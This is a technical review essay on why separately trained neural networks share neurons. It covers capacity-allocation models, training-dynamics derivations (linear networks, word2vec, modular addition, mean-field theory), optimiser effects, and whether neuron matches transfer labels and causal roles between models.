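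One of the model's own sources has such a ceiling. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature $i$ as the fraction of a dimension that it occupies,

$$C_i = \frac{(\mathbf{W}_i\cdot\mathbf{W}_i)^2}{\sum_j (\mathbf{W}_i\cdot\mathbf{W}_j)^2},$$

where $\mathbf{W}_i$ is the feature's arrow in the space of activations. Three arrows at 120 degrees in a plane have a capacity of ⅔ each, which adds up to the two available dimensions. No feature can have more than 1. In a small network with a squaring nonlinearity, they show that the best allocation gives the most important features a full dimension each and ignores the least important. The features in between share dimensions if the features are sparse enough. If we put a power law of importance into their solution, the number of features with a full dimension grows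 in proportion to the number of dimensions, whatever the exponent. The sublinear growth is therefore not a general consequence of dividing up capacity. It enters when Dravid and colleagues replace capped capacity with an uncapped score.

Sublinear growth can also arise in other ways. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) studies features that take more than one unit to represent well, as a feature with several dimensions might. Suppose frequency falls with rank as $r^{-(1+a)}$, and the loss on a feature falls as $n^{-b}$ when $n$ units represent it. If $a < b$, the number of features that get a unit grows in proportion to the total number of units, $N$. If $a > b$, minimising the total loss assigns so many units to the common features that the number of features that get a unit grows only as $N^{(1+b)/(1+a)}$. The paper analyses sparse autoencoders,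 but the same could happen with neurons, and the near-duplicate neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2 look rather like an example. We can't tell the two mechanisms apart from a growth curve with an exponent of 0.6.

### Assumptions about networks and features

The utility term also assumes that the network benefits from having a feature on a single neuron. In a real network, the layer's output is a weighted sum of all its neurons, so it can pick out a feature along a diagonal direction just as well. Yet rotating the layer's activations changes Dravid and colleagues' objective, whereas rotating the hidden layer in Scherlis and colleagues' network changes neither the capacities nor the loss. Dravid and colleagues' model therefore calculates how many features get their own neuron, but doesn't explain why training should favour single neurons at all. That question is harder, and the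 answer presumably has to involve the nonlinearity.

It also assumes that training reaches the best allocation. Gradient descent reduces the error in predicting the next token. Dravid and colleagues argue that isolation helps with this, but they do not show that training solves their allocation problem. Nor do they show that a network can realise every allocation within the budget, which they derive only as an upper bound. (Scherlis and colleagues do check this for their own solution.)

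The account also requires separately trained networks to have the same ranking of features. Otherwise, a feature that is well isolated in one network might not be in another. This requirement is most plausibly met by networks trained on the same text. The account also requires features to be uncorrelated, which is plainly untrue of language. For example, a feature for JavaScript and a feature for code will often be active together. Lastly, interference must be independent between networks. If the statistics of the data favour mixing certain features, for instance because they rarely occur together, two networks could arrive at similar mixtures. Polysemantic neurons would then match too, and a match would be weaker evidence that a feature is well isolated.

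The number of neurons is the formula's only network-specific input. This number does not change during training, so the formula predicts as many shared neurons before training as after, though untrained networks have almost none. It therefore cannot explain when shared neurons form. The formula also omits the starting weights and the optimiser, and a change in the training objective could enter only through $\beta$ or $\kappa$. Because it identifies features only by rank, it predicts how many neurons are shared but not which ones. Accounts that do include time start from much simpler networks.

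### Could β be measured independently?

If researchers could measure $\beta$ without counting neurons, the model would make a real prediction. But $\beta$ is hard to infer from how fast the loss falls with network size. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) used a toy model that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022. The network compresses $n$ sparse features into $m$ dimensions, far fewer than $n$, and is trained to reconstruct them. The frequency of the features falls with rank as $r^{-a}$. When the network represents only the most frequent features, the loss falls as $m^{-(a-1)}$, so the loss curve determines $a$. When it represents all of them with overlaps, the squared overlaps shrink as $1/m$ and so does the loss, for any $a$ up to about 1.5. For larger $a$, the exponent is about $2(a-1)$.

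Liu and colleagues found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 in OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models and concluded that language models are in the regime with overlaps. In that regime, the loss contains little information about the spectrum, but it may still rule out some values of $\beta$. If importance were frequency, $\beta = 2$ would give a loss exponent of 2, more than twice what they measured. Only values of $\beta$ up to about 1.5 would be compatible, which would put the exponent for shared neurons at 0.67 or more, at the top of the observed range. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they found the rule for the exponents in experiments and did not derive it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, adds that their measurements on language models treat tokens as features and cover only the final layer, so they do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of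 the network.

Other papers measure feature frequency more directly. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a rough power law for how often the learned features are active, with a sharp drop among the rarest. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also describes frequencies close to Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one over its rank. It suggests that features active early in the autoencoder's training receive more gradient and improve faster, so the measured frequencies may partly reflect the autoencoder. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) instead groups text samples on which a language model has similar gradients and measures how group size falls with rank.

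| Measured quantity | Exponent | Implied growth exponent of shared neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Token frequency (Liu and colleagues) | about 1 | about 1 |
| Activity of sparse-autoencoder features | 1.00–1.20 | 0.83–1.00 |
| Size of gradient clusters | 1.24, uncertain by at least 0.2 | about 0.7–0.96 |
| Value of $\beta$ that the model needs | 1.4–2.0 | 0.5–0.7 |

The measured spectra are all flatter than the model requires, although the uncertainty of the last measurement just about reaches the required range. This doesn't refute the model, because a feature's importance depends on how much it helps each time it occurs as well as on its frequency. If common features help more per occurrence, importance falls faster than frequency and $\beta$ is larger than these figures. But rare features may well help more per occurrence, since rare events are harder to predict without them, and then $\beta$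 would be smaller and further from the required range.

Statistics of language can predict an exponent in at least one related case. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts how fast the loss falls with the amount of training text. It uses two measured power laws. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance $n$ between them as $n^{-b}$, and the gap between the uncertainty about the next token and its limit shrinks with context length $n$ as $n^{-\gamma}$. With $P$ tokens of text, random error in an estimated correlation is of order $P^{-1/2}$, so a network can detect correlations only up to a distance of about $P^{1/(2b)}$. If it quickly learns to use the context up to that distance, the reducible part of the loss falls as $P^{-\gamma/(2b)}$. For a collection of short children's stories, $\gamma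 = 0.325$ and $b = 0.88$ give an exponent of 0.185, and for Wikipedia articles, 0.265 and 0.94 give 0.141. The formula has no free parameters, and both exponents agree with the loss curves of small transformers.

Neither statistic can serve as $\beta$. (Cagnetta and colleagues also use the letter $\beta$, but for what is $b$ here, which describes distance in the text rather than the importance of features.) Their theory works partly because it doesn't require a list of features. Measuring $\beta$ in a similar way would require a list drawn up without looking at neurons, and an estimate of how much each feature reduces the loss. Their tests also cover contexts of only a few tens of tokens, and they estimate $\gamma$ with trained networks, though different architectures give consistent values.

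The capacity-allocation model can be used to estimate $\beta$ from two networks of the same size. Substituting its solution into the correlation formula implies that the neurons for the feature of rank $r$ should correlate at $1-(r/r_0)^\beta$, so the number of pairs with a correlation of at least $\rho$ should be proportional to $(1-\rho)^{1/\beta}$. If the model is right, this estimate of $\beta$ should agree with the one from the growth curve.

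Existing counts suggest that the formula might not fit real neurons. In Nandan and colleagues' GPT-2 small models, raising the cutoff from 0.4 to 0.6 reduced the number of universal neurons by a factor of 4.7. Their cutoff applies to how far a neuron's best correlation exceeds a baseline, its best correlation with a rotated layer, so the comparison depends on that baseline. If the baseline was zero for every neuron, the formula gives a factor of 1.2 with $\beta = 2$ and 1.3 with $\beta = 1.4$. If it was 0.3, the factors are 1.7 and 2.2. The baseline would have to be almost 0.4 to produce the observed drop. Real neurons therefore seem to have many more middling correlations than the formula allows, though the baseline surely varies between neurons. A proper test would use the correlations of the individual Rosetta pairs, which Dravid and colleagues computed to find the matches.

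## Which parts of the story have been derived from gradient descent?

Theorists have derived what a network learns, and when, for several kinds of network far simpler than a language model. These derivations explain much of why separately trained networks learn the same features in the same order. They explain much less about single neurons, because most of these networks have no preferred coordinates. Simon and colleagues compare such solvable cases with the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which gave physicists intuition for systems they could not solve.

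### Deep linear networks learn strong patterns first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, $\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{W}_2\mathbf{W}_1\mathbf{x}$, trained to minimise squared error. They assumed uncorrelated inputs with equal variance. The course of training then depends on the data only through the correlations between inputs and outputs, which one can write as a sum of patterns,

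$$\boldsymbol\Sigma = \sum_k s_k\,\mathbf{u}_k\mathbf{v}_k^{\top}.$$

Pattern $k$ links a direction $\mathbf{v}_k$ in the input to a direction $\mathbf{u}_k$ in the output, with strength $s_k$. Let $\mathbf{a}_k$ be the weights from $\mathbf{v}_k$ into the hidden layer and $\mathbf{b}_k$ the weights from the hidden layer to $\mathbf{u}_k$, each with one entry per hidden neuron. With very small steps and learning rate $\eta$, gradient descent becomes

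$$\frac{d\mathbf{a}_k}{dt} = \eta\,(s_k - \mathbf{a}_k\cdot\mathbf{b}_k)\,\mathbf{b}_k - \eta\sum_{j\neq k}(\mathbf{a}_k\cdot\mathbf{b}_j)\,\mathbf{b}_j,$$

with a matching equation for $\mathbf{b}_k$. The first term makes $\mathbf{a}_k$ and $\mathbf{b}_k$ grow together until their product equals $s_k$. The sum pushes different patterns towards perpendicular directions in the hidden layer. If they start out perpendicular, the sum is zero and stays zero, so each pattern evolves as if it were alone.

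Suppose $\mathbf{a}_k$ and $\mathbf{b}_k$ also start out parallel and equally long, with lengths $a$ and $b$. The growth equation for the amount learned, $u = ab$, then follows:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = b\,\frac{da}{dt} + a\,\frac{db}{dt} = \eta\,(a^2+b^2)(s-u) = 2\eta\,u\,(s-u).$$

The factor $u$ is responsible for the slow start. Weights into the hidden layer have little effect until the weights out of it have grown, and the other way round. Solving the equation gives an S-shaped curve,

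$$u(t) = \frac{s}{1+(s/u_0-1)\,e^{-2\eta s t}}.$$

In this example, two patterns with strengths 3 and 1 both start at $u_0 = 0.001$, and $\eta = 1$. The table shows how much of each pattern the network has learned, as a percentage of its final strength.

| Time | Pattern with $s=3$ | Pattern with $s=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 98% | 5% |
| 3 | 100% | 29% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% |

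The network nearly finishes learning the strong pattern before it learns much of the weak one. If the hidden layer has only $n$ neurons and the data contain more than $n$ patterns, the only stable end point contains the $n$ strongest. So the data determine both which patterns the network learns and in what order.

Saxe and colleagues checked the formula in simulations that started from small random weights, without the perpendicular arrangement. The task had 32 inputs, each with 1,000 output properties generated by a branching tree. The formula was a reasonable approximation for linear networks and even for tanh networks, though they warn that the tanh result probably depends on the task.

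The order also depends on the loss. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies the same equations to a simplified model of next-token prediction. With an ordinary squared loss, the network learns the strong patterns first, but with a particular reweighting of the loss, it learns all of them at the same time.

### Word2vec: features from word counts

Word2vec is a 2013 algorithm that learns a vector for each word, so that words that often occur near each other get similar vectors. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) derives what a close approximation of word2vec learns from real text.

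Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ together in a short stretch of text. Karkada and colleagues expand word2vec's loss in powers of the inner product $x = \mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_j$ of two word vectors and keep terms up to $x^2$. For each pair of words, this leaves

$$\tfrac14 G\,x^2 - D\,x = \tfrac14 G\left(x - \frac{2D}{G}\right)^2 + \text{const},$$

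where $D$ is the weighted difference between $P_{ij}$ and the chance level $P_iP_j$, and $G$ is their weighted sum. The loss therefore pulls each inner product towards the target $2D/G$. With equal weights on the two terms, the target is

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}.$$

The target is 0 for pairs of words that occur together as often as expected by chance, 1 for pairs that occur together three times as often as that, and −2 for pairs that never occur together.

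If the weighting also makes $G$ the same for every pair, training amounts to approximating the matrix $\mathbf{M}$ by $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{W}^{\top}$, where the rows of $\mathbf{W}$ are the word vectors. The dynamics are then those of the linear network, so the model learns the eigenvectors of $\mathbf{M}$ one at a time, from largest eigenvalue to smallest. Learning an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ and starting strength $\varepsilon$ takes a time of about $\ln(\lambda/\varepsilon)/\lambda$. A model with $d$ dimensions learns the top $d$ eigenvectors, so one can compute its features without training it.

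Karkada and colleagues tested this on 2 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and embeddings of 200 dimensions. Word2vec completed 68.0 percent of a standard set of analogies (man is to woman as king is to what?), and the approximation completed 65.1 percent. Computing the top eigenvectors of $\mathbf{M}$ directly, without training, gave 66.3 percent and took about ten minutes on a consumer graphics card. The same procedure gave only 8.4 percent when applied to $\log(P_{ij}/P_iP_j)$, the matrix word2vec would reproduce if it had unlimited dimensions. Knowing that minimum of the loss was evidently not enough to predict what word2vec learns, because a model with few dimensions reaches a quite different solution.

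The leading features are recognisable topics. In word2vec itself, the words closest to the first feature are personal names, those closest to the second concern government, and those closest to the third concern geography. Warfare is the topic of the 11th. By the 100th, the closest words have no obvious theme. More abstract relations, such as the one between "went" and "going", are mostly spread over a handful of features.

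The theory rests on four assumptions. Two of them, very small starting weights and exact gradients with tiny steps, seem harmless, since the predicted learning curves fit runs with large starting weights and ordinary mini-batches. The other two, the expansion of the loss and the constant $G$, change the algorithm, and the evidence for them is that the resulting features and scores closely match word2vec's. The proof is also incomplete for random starting weights, where Karkada and colleagues discard terms that become small and conjecture that the argument can be made rigorous. They also use one vector per word, whereas word2vec trains two.

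Of the derivations discussed here, this one uses the most realistic data, and it implies a strong form of universality. Two models trained on the same text from different seeds learn the same features in the same order, and a small model's features are the first that a larger model learns. But this universality doesn't extend to coordinates. The loss depends only on inner products, so rotating all the word vectors together doesn't change it. The random starting weights also favour no direction, so every rotation of the final vectors is equally likely. If we applied Gurnee and colleagues' test to the coordinates of two such models, the average excess correlation over the rotated baseline should be zero.

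### Modular addition produces specialised neurons

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, analyse two-layer networks with a nonlinearity. All weights start close to zero, and at any moment each neuron is either dormant, meaning too small to affect the output, or active. A dormant neuron $i$ has a utility,

$$U_i(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[f_i(x;\theta)\cdot r(x)\big],\qquad r(x) = y(x) - f_{\text{active}}(x),$$

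where $f_i$ is the neuron's own contribution to the output and $r$ the error that the active neurons leave. The utility is high if the neuron's contribution correlates with what is still missing.

Dormant neurons do not influence each other, because none of them changes the error $r$. Each grows as it turns towards the direction that maximizes its own utility, until one is large enough to count as active. The active neurons then jointly reduce the loss until it levels off, which leaves a new error for the remaining dormant neurons. Kunin and colleagues model training as an alternation between these two steps. For linear networks, their model gives the same learning order as Saxe and colleagues' solution, and a conjectured version for correlated inputs agrees with simulations.

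They then applied it to adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by $p$. The network represents the number $a$ by a template vector $\mathbf{x}$ of length $p$, shifted cyclically by $a$ places and written $a\cdot\mathbf{x}$. Each neuron computes

$$\big(\mathbf{u}\cdot(a\cdot\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{v}\cdot(b\cdot\mathbf{x})\big)^2\,\mathbf{w}.$$

The Fourier coefficient $\hat{x}[k]$ measures how much of a wave with frequency $k$ the template contains. Kunin and colleagues prove that the utility's only local maxima occur where $\mathbf{u}$, $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{w}$ are all cosine waves at the frequency $\xi$ with the largest coefficient. Their phases must also satisfy $s_u + s_v = s_w + s_x$, where $s_x$ is the template's phase at $\xi$. From almost any starting weights, a dormant neuron therefore aligns with a single frequency. Once a group of neurons has learned that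 frequency, the error no longer contains it, and the remaining neurons repeat the process with the frequency that has the next-largest coefficient.

In the experiment, $p$ was 20 and the template contained three waves with coefficients of 10, 5 and 2.5. The greatest possible utility is proportional to the cube of the coefficient, so each wave has an eighth of the maximum utility of the previous one and takes much longer to learn. According to the formula, the loss should fall from 6.56 to 1.56, then to 0.31 and finally to zero. Six neurons are enough to represent one frequency exactly, so the network was given 18. It learned the three frequencies in the predicted order.

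This is a real derivation of single-neuron specialisation, but it doesn't quite yield universal neurons. The theorem fixes the frequency and one relation among the phases, which leaves two phases free. For most frequencies, if the input phases of two neurons in different networks differ by $\delta_u$ and $\delta_v$, the correlation between their squared sums works out as

$$\rho = \frac{\cos 2\delta_u + \cos 2\delta_v + 8\cos\delta_u\cos\delta_v}{10}.$$

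The correlation is 0.4 if both phases differ by an eighth of a cycle, and zero if one differs by a quarter of a cycle and the other matches. Two networks could use the same frequencies and still have few closely matching neurons, unless they had enough neurons per frequency to cover the range of phases.

The predicted order also depends on the template. Most work on this task represents each number by a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, which has equal coefficients at every frequency. In that case the theorem doesn't predict which frequency a neuron takes, and the outcome presumably depends on the neuron's starting weights.

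Other restrictions are more technical. The network trains on the complete table of $p^2$ sums. Kunin and colleagues assume that all neurons in a group become active together. They prove that their two-step procedure converges to true gradient flow only for diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own hidden unit. The method covers only two-layer networks. Real loss curves often have no visible steps, although many small steps could add up to a smooth curve.

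Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, link the same wave-like features to a different property of gradient descent. A classifier's margin is how far the score of the right answer exceeds that of the highest-scoring wrong answer, for weights of a given overall size. A network that already classifies every example correctly can still reduce its loss by enlarging the margin. This kind of argument describes the result of training but not how the network gets there, so it cannot give the order or timing of features. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) addresses timing. Grokking is the delayed jump from memorising training examples to handling new ones, which researchers mostly study on small algorithmic tasks like this one.

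### The mean-field limit: one population for every seed

Kunin and colleagues distinguish regimes of training by the scale of the starting weights. When these weights are very large, training hardly changes what the neurons respond to, and the network fits the data with its initial random features. Trained language models can't be in that regime, because they have shared neurons and untrained ones have almost none. Very small weights give the step-by-step learning described above. Intermediate weights give the mean-field regime, which Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, among others, described in 2018. Mean-field theory describes a very wide layer as a population of neurons, much as one describes a gas by its density instead of its molecules.

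Let the network's output be the average of its $n$ neurons' contributions $\varphi(x;\theta_i)$. As $n$ grows, the average becomes an integral over a density $\rho_t(\theta)$, which specifies what proportion of neurons have weights near $\theta$ at time $t$:

$$f_t(x) = \int \varphi(x;\theta)\,\rho_t(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

A single neuron contributes only $1/n$ of the output, so it has no noticeable effect on the others. It moves downhill on a landscape that the whole population determines,

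$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla V(\theta;\rho_t),\qquad V(\theta;\rho_t) = -\mathbb{E}_x\big[\varphi(x;\theta)\cdot(y(x)-f_t(x))\big].$$

$V$ is the utility with its sign reversed, except that the error now includes the contributions of all neurons. If every neuron follows this rule, the density obeys

$$\frac{\partial\rho_t}{\partial t} = \nabla\cdot\big(\rho_t\,\nabla V(\theta;\rho_t)\big).$$

The equation is deterministic. The seed sets which neurons a network starts with, but every seed draws them from the same distribution, so the density at the end of training does not depend on the seed.

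This gives a formula for $p(g)$, the probability that a training run produces a neuron for the function $g$. Let $q$ be the proportion of the final population whose correlation with $g$ is at least $c$. The neurons behave almost like independent draws, so

$$p(g) \approx 1-(1-q)^n.$$

If each neuron independently has a one in a thousand chance of becoming a particular type of neuron, a layer of 1,000 neurons has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one of that type. For a layer of GPT-2 medium, which has 4,096 neurons, the chance is 98 percent. A type of neuron can therefore be nearly universal across models even though any given neuron is very unlikely to become one.

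However, finding $q$ requires solving the density equation, which for natural text would take a mathematical description of the text and of everything the other layers do. The limit also predicts too much universality. Two very wide networks would be two large samples from one density, so nearly every neuron in one would have a close counterpart in the other. The number of Rosetta pairs would grow in proportion to $n$, an exponent of 1, but Dravid and colleagues measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7. The proportion of neurons with a strong match would rise towards 100 percent, but in GPT-2 it is a few percent and is lower in the medium model than in the small one.

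The probable reason is that transformers are not scaled up in the way the mean-field limit requires. In that limit, the layer gets wider while its input keeps the same number of dimensions, so the neurons eventually fill the space of possible weights. A GPT-2 layer has four times as many neurons as the hidden state has dimensions, whatever the size of the model. The weight space therefore gains dimensions as neurons are added, and the neurons never fill it.

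### Why would a feature settle on one neuron?

Most derivations don't explain why features align with individual neurons. A linear network works equally well with any rotation of its hidden layer. The nonlinearity removes that freedom, but a network can still spread a feature over many neurons. To explain alignment, a theory has to show that gradient descent tends to concentrate features in single neurons rather than spread them out.

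The growth law for dormant neurons in Kunin and colleagues' framework suggests one way this could happen. If a neuron's weights have overall size $m$, then

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \eta\,\kappa\,m^{\kappa-1}\,U,$$

where $\kappa$ is the number of weights multiplied together in the neuron's contribution when the weights are small. Consider two dormant neurons that already point in the best direction for the same feature, with sizes 0.02 and 0.01. In a linear network $\kappa = 2$, both neurons grow exponentially, and the larger stays twice as large as the smaller. When it reaches size 1, the other has reached 0.5, so the feature is spread over both. With the squaring nonlinearity $\kappa = 3$, and it is $1/m$ that falls at a constant rate. While the larger neuron goes from $1/m = 50$ to 1, the smaller goes from 100 to 51, which is a size of about 0.02. One neuron has nearly all of the feature, at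 least until the error changes and the others get another chance.

Kunin and colleagues describe such a race among attention heads in a simplified transformer, where $\kappa$ is also 3. The first head to reach the threshold learns the strongest component that the active heads have not yet captured.

The MLP neurons of a language model probably don't work this way. GPT-2's nonlinearity is almost a straight line near zero, so neurons with very small weights behave roughly like linear ones, with $\kappa = 2$. The nonlinearity's curvature would have to separate them later in training, when the neurons already interact and the equations are much harder to solve. No one seems to have derived this stage for transformers.

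### Adam and the coordinates of the hidden state

The optimiser can also make coordinates special. Plain gradient descent moves the weights along the negative gradient, whichever axes are used to describe them. Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, divides each coordinate's step by a running estimate of that coordinate's typical gradient size, so the direction of its step depends on the choice of axes. Suppose the first gradient is (1, 0.01). Adam's first step is equally large in both coordinates, so it runs diagonally. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes about (0.71, −0.70). Adam again moves equally far along both axes, but in the original coordinates this step runs along the first axis alone.

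*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) describes a puzzle about the hidden state. No nonlinearity acts on the hidden state coordinate by coordinate, so its coordinates should be interchangeable with any rotation of them. Yet in a model with 200 million parameters, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer sometimes took extreme values.

Elhage and colleagues tested several possible explanations for the extreme values in the hidden state's coordinates. The extreme values persisted when they replaced layer normalisation, which depends slightly on the coordinates, with a version that does not. Rotating the hidden state of a trained model had a negligible effect on its loss, so the finished model doesn't need these particular coordinates. They then trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the hidden state and the layers. It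 performed just as well, but the extreme values now appeared in the coordinates the layers compute in, and the hidden state had none. When every layer had its own rotation, the extreme values almost disappeared. Adam was the most likely remaining explanation, though they say they can't conclusively attribute the extreme values to it.

In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which treats all directions alike. The excess kurtosis of the hidden state rose above 100 with Adam and stayed at about zero with SGD. The SGD run needed roughly 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. They call the result conclusive, and for this one small model it is certainly hard to explain another way, but they note that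 they don't know how Adam produces the privileged basis.

These experiments concern the hidden state, not MLP neurons, whose coordinates the nonlinearity already singles out. Adam may strengthen the alignment of features with neurons or make no difference. But the experiments do show that a theory based on plain gradient flow can leave out a large effect in a real transformer, and nearly all the derivations above use gradient flow.

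### Features that share a neuron by accident

Even if training pushes features onto single neurons, two features can end up on the same one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a cause of this besides superposition, which Lecomte and colleagues identified in 2024 in models with at least as many neurons as features. The random starting weights can associate several features with the same neuron, and either noise or a penalty that favours sparse activations can then keep them there. Lecomte and colleagues established the mechanism in stylised settings and also observed it in trained models.

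A rough calculation indicates how common such accidents could be. If 1,000 features each settle independently on one of 10,000 neurons, about 50 pairs of features will share a neuron, even though nine tenths of the neurons remain free. Around 90 percent of the features will have a neuron to themselves in any one network, and about 82 percent will in both of two networks. The accidental pairs differ from seed to seed, so these polysemantic neurons would rarely have counterparts, which fits the capacity-allocation model's assumption of independent interference. It also means that a theory using only the data and architecture could at most predict how many of these neurons there will be, not which ones.

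### Would another optimiser produce other features?

In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have judged optimisers too much by speed. A neural network's loss has many minima, and different optimisers can reach different ones. The paper proposes choosing an optimiser partly for the kind of solution it favours, as engineers already do with architectures. It is a position paper, but more recent work on Muon, a newer optimiser, gives its argument some support.

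Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole, adjusting the matrix of proposed changes to have equal strength in every direction in which it acts. In the linear network, the weights for every pattern then grow at the same constant rate, regardless of the pattern's strength. With the strengths of 3 and 1 used earlier, the network learns equal amounts of both patterns until the weak one is complete at about $t = 1$. The strong one is complete at about $t = 1.7$. Under gradient descent, the strong pattern finished long before the weak one.

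*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports that early in training, gradient descent has learned only the largest component, whereas a simplified Muon learns all of them together. The paper also describes networks trained on images with two competing features that both predict the label. Although the training data were identical, a different feature dominated under Muon than under gradient descent. Neither optimiser was consistently better at avoiding misleading features, since that also depended on the data.

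*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) compares the two optimizers on language models and image classifiers. Muon's features were more useful for other tasks and held up better when the inputs were corrupted. They also had a higher effective rank, which roughly means that the hidden states made fuller use of their dimensions. The paper proves the difference in rank for one simple classification problem.

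None of this work counts shared neurons. The optimiser evidently affects both the order in which a network learns its features and their relative strength. If neurons are scarce, that could change which features get one. Muon also treats all rotations of a weight matrix alike, so if Adam is the reason the coordinates of the hidden state are special, they should be less special in models trained with Muon. Somebody could test both ideas by training the same small language model from several seeds with each optimiser, then counting the neurons shared within each group and between the two.

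### What the derivations deliver

The derivations that involve size imply that the number of features grows in proportion to the network's width until the data contain no more features. A linear network with $n$ neurons learns the $n$ strongest patterns, a word2vec-like model learns one feature per dimension, and in modular addition about six neurons are enough for each frequency. None of these derivations produces an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7. To explain such an exponent, a theory of training dynamics would have to show that the most important features can absorb capacity without limit during training, as in the capacity-allocation model, or that the exponent has another cause.

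No derivation in the table combines single-neuron alignment with realistic data.

| Derivation | Order of learning | Feature identity | Single-neuron alignment | Scaling with size | Realistic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear networks (Saxe and colleagues) | Yes, strongest first | Yes, from input–output correlations | No, any rotation is equivalent | One pattern per neuron | No, assumes uncorrelated inputs |
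| Word2vec-like models (Karkada and colleagues) | Yes, largest eigenvalue first | Yes, from co-occurrence counts | No, any rotation is equivalent | One feature per dimension | Yes, Wikipedia text |
| Modular addition (Kunin and colleagues) | Yes, if the template's coefficients differ | Yes, single frequencies | Yes, but with free phases | About six neurons per frequency | No, complete table of sums |
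| Mean-field limit | Only by solving the density equation | Only by solving the density equation | Not in general | Shared neurons in proportion to width | Not solved for text |

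## Would such a theory let findings about one model carry over to another?

Researchers can already match neurons across two models to find the ones they share, if they can inspect the internals of both. With a theory of training, they could also predict when a match should hold and what to expect in a model nobody has inspected. How much that would help depends partly on the second model, which may be trained from another seed with the same recipe, differ in size, come from another family, or be the first model after post-training. It also depends on which findings they want to carry over.

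### What a match between neurons carries over

Researchers may want to reuse a neuron's label, its causal role or an intervention in another model. The label describes what the neuron responds to, such as JavaScript code. The causal role is what the neuron contributes to the model's later computation and predictions. An intervention is a deliberate change to the model, such as holding the neuron at zero, that has a known effect on behaviour.

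Both matching tests compare activations, so a match is mainly evidence about labels. Suppose a neuron in model A correlates with some feature $g$ at $\cos\theta_1$, and its match in model B correlates with A's neuron at $\cos\theta_2$. B's neuron then correlates with $g$ at $\cos(\theta_1+\theta_2)$ or higher. The correlation is $\cos\theta_1\cos\theta_2$ if the part of the activation of B's neuron that A's neuron doesn't explain is uncorrelated with $g$.

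| Neuron in A with the feature | Neuron in A with neuron in B | Neuron in B with the feature, if the rest is unrelated | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 | −0.02 |

Even if a label's correlation with one neuron and that neuron's correlation with a second are both 0.7, which many people would call strong, the label could be completely wrong for the second neuron. The Rosetta test sets no minimum correlation, so anyone who wants to carry a label across a Rosetta pair should check the pair's correlation first.

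A match also depends on the inputs. Dravid and colleagues matched two vision models once on real images and once on generated ones. The generated images gave about 93 percent as many matches, and the overlap between the two sets (shared matches divided by all matches in either set) was roughly 0.8. By these figures, about one in seven of the matches found with real images disappeared with generated ones. For language models, they used text from The Pile, a large public collection in which conversation makes up about 4 percent of the tokens. Most of that conversation is subtitles, chat logs, forum posts and emails, which look rather different from an assistant's conversations.

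Causal roles are harder to carry over, because the correlation doesn't depend on a neuron's output weights. Two neurons could be active on the same tokens and push the prediction in opposite directions. Redundancy can also change the size of the effect. Suppose both models raise the score of some token by 2 whenever a feature is present. Model A does it with one neuron, and model B with four near-duplicates that contribute 0.5 each. All five neurons correlate perfectly, but zeroing the matched neuron lowers the score by 2 in A and by 0.5 in B.

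The existing experiments don't test whether matched neurons have the same effect. Nandan and colleagues zeroed universal neurons as a group, so they could not compare the two members of a matched pair. The experiment in which a Rosetta neuron picked out JavaScript functions used only the neuron's activations, so it supports the neuron's label but doesn't test its causal role. A direct test would zero each neuron of a pair in its own model, record how the probability of every next token changes, and correlate the two neurons' effects across the text. This would be easy with two GPT-2 models that differ only in their seed.

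A dynamical theory derives a network's output weights along with everything else, so it can show how matched neurons affect the output, which matching alone cannot. In Kunin and colleagues' analysis of modular addition, the phases of a neuron's two input waves determine the phase of its output wave. Two such neurons that respond to the same inputs must therefore push the output in the same direction, though the strength can differ if one network has more neurons for that frequency.

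### Matching is cheap but needs access to both models

Dravid and colleagues ran each match on eight A100 GPUs. Matching two models of around 100 million parameters took about half an hour (4 GPU-hours), and matching two of around 30 billion took about 24 hours (192 GPU-hours). At $2 per GPU-hour, the largest match would cost less than $400.

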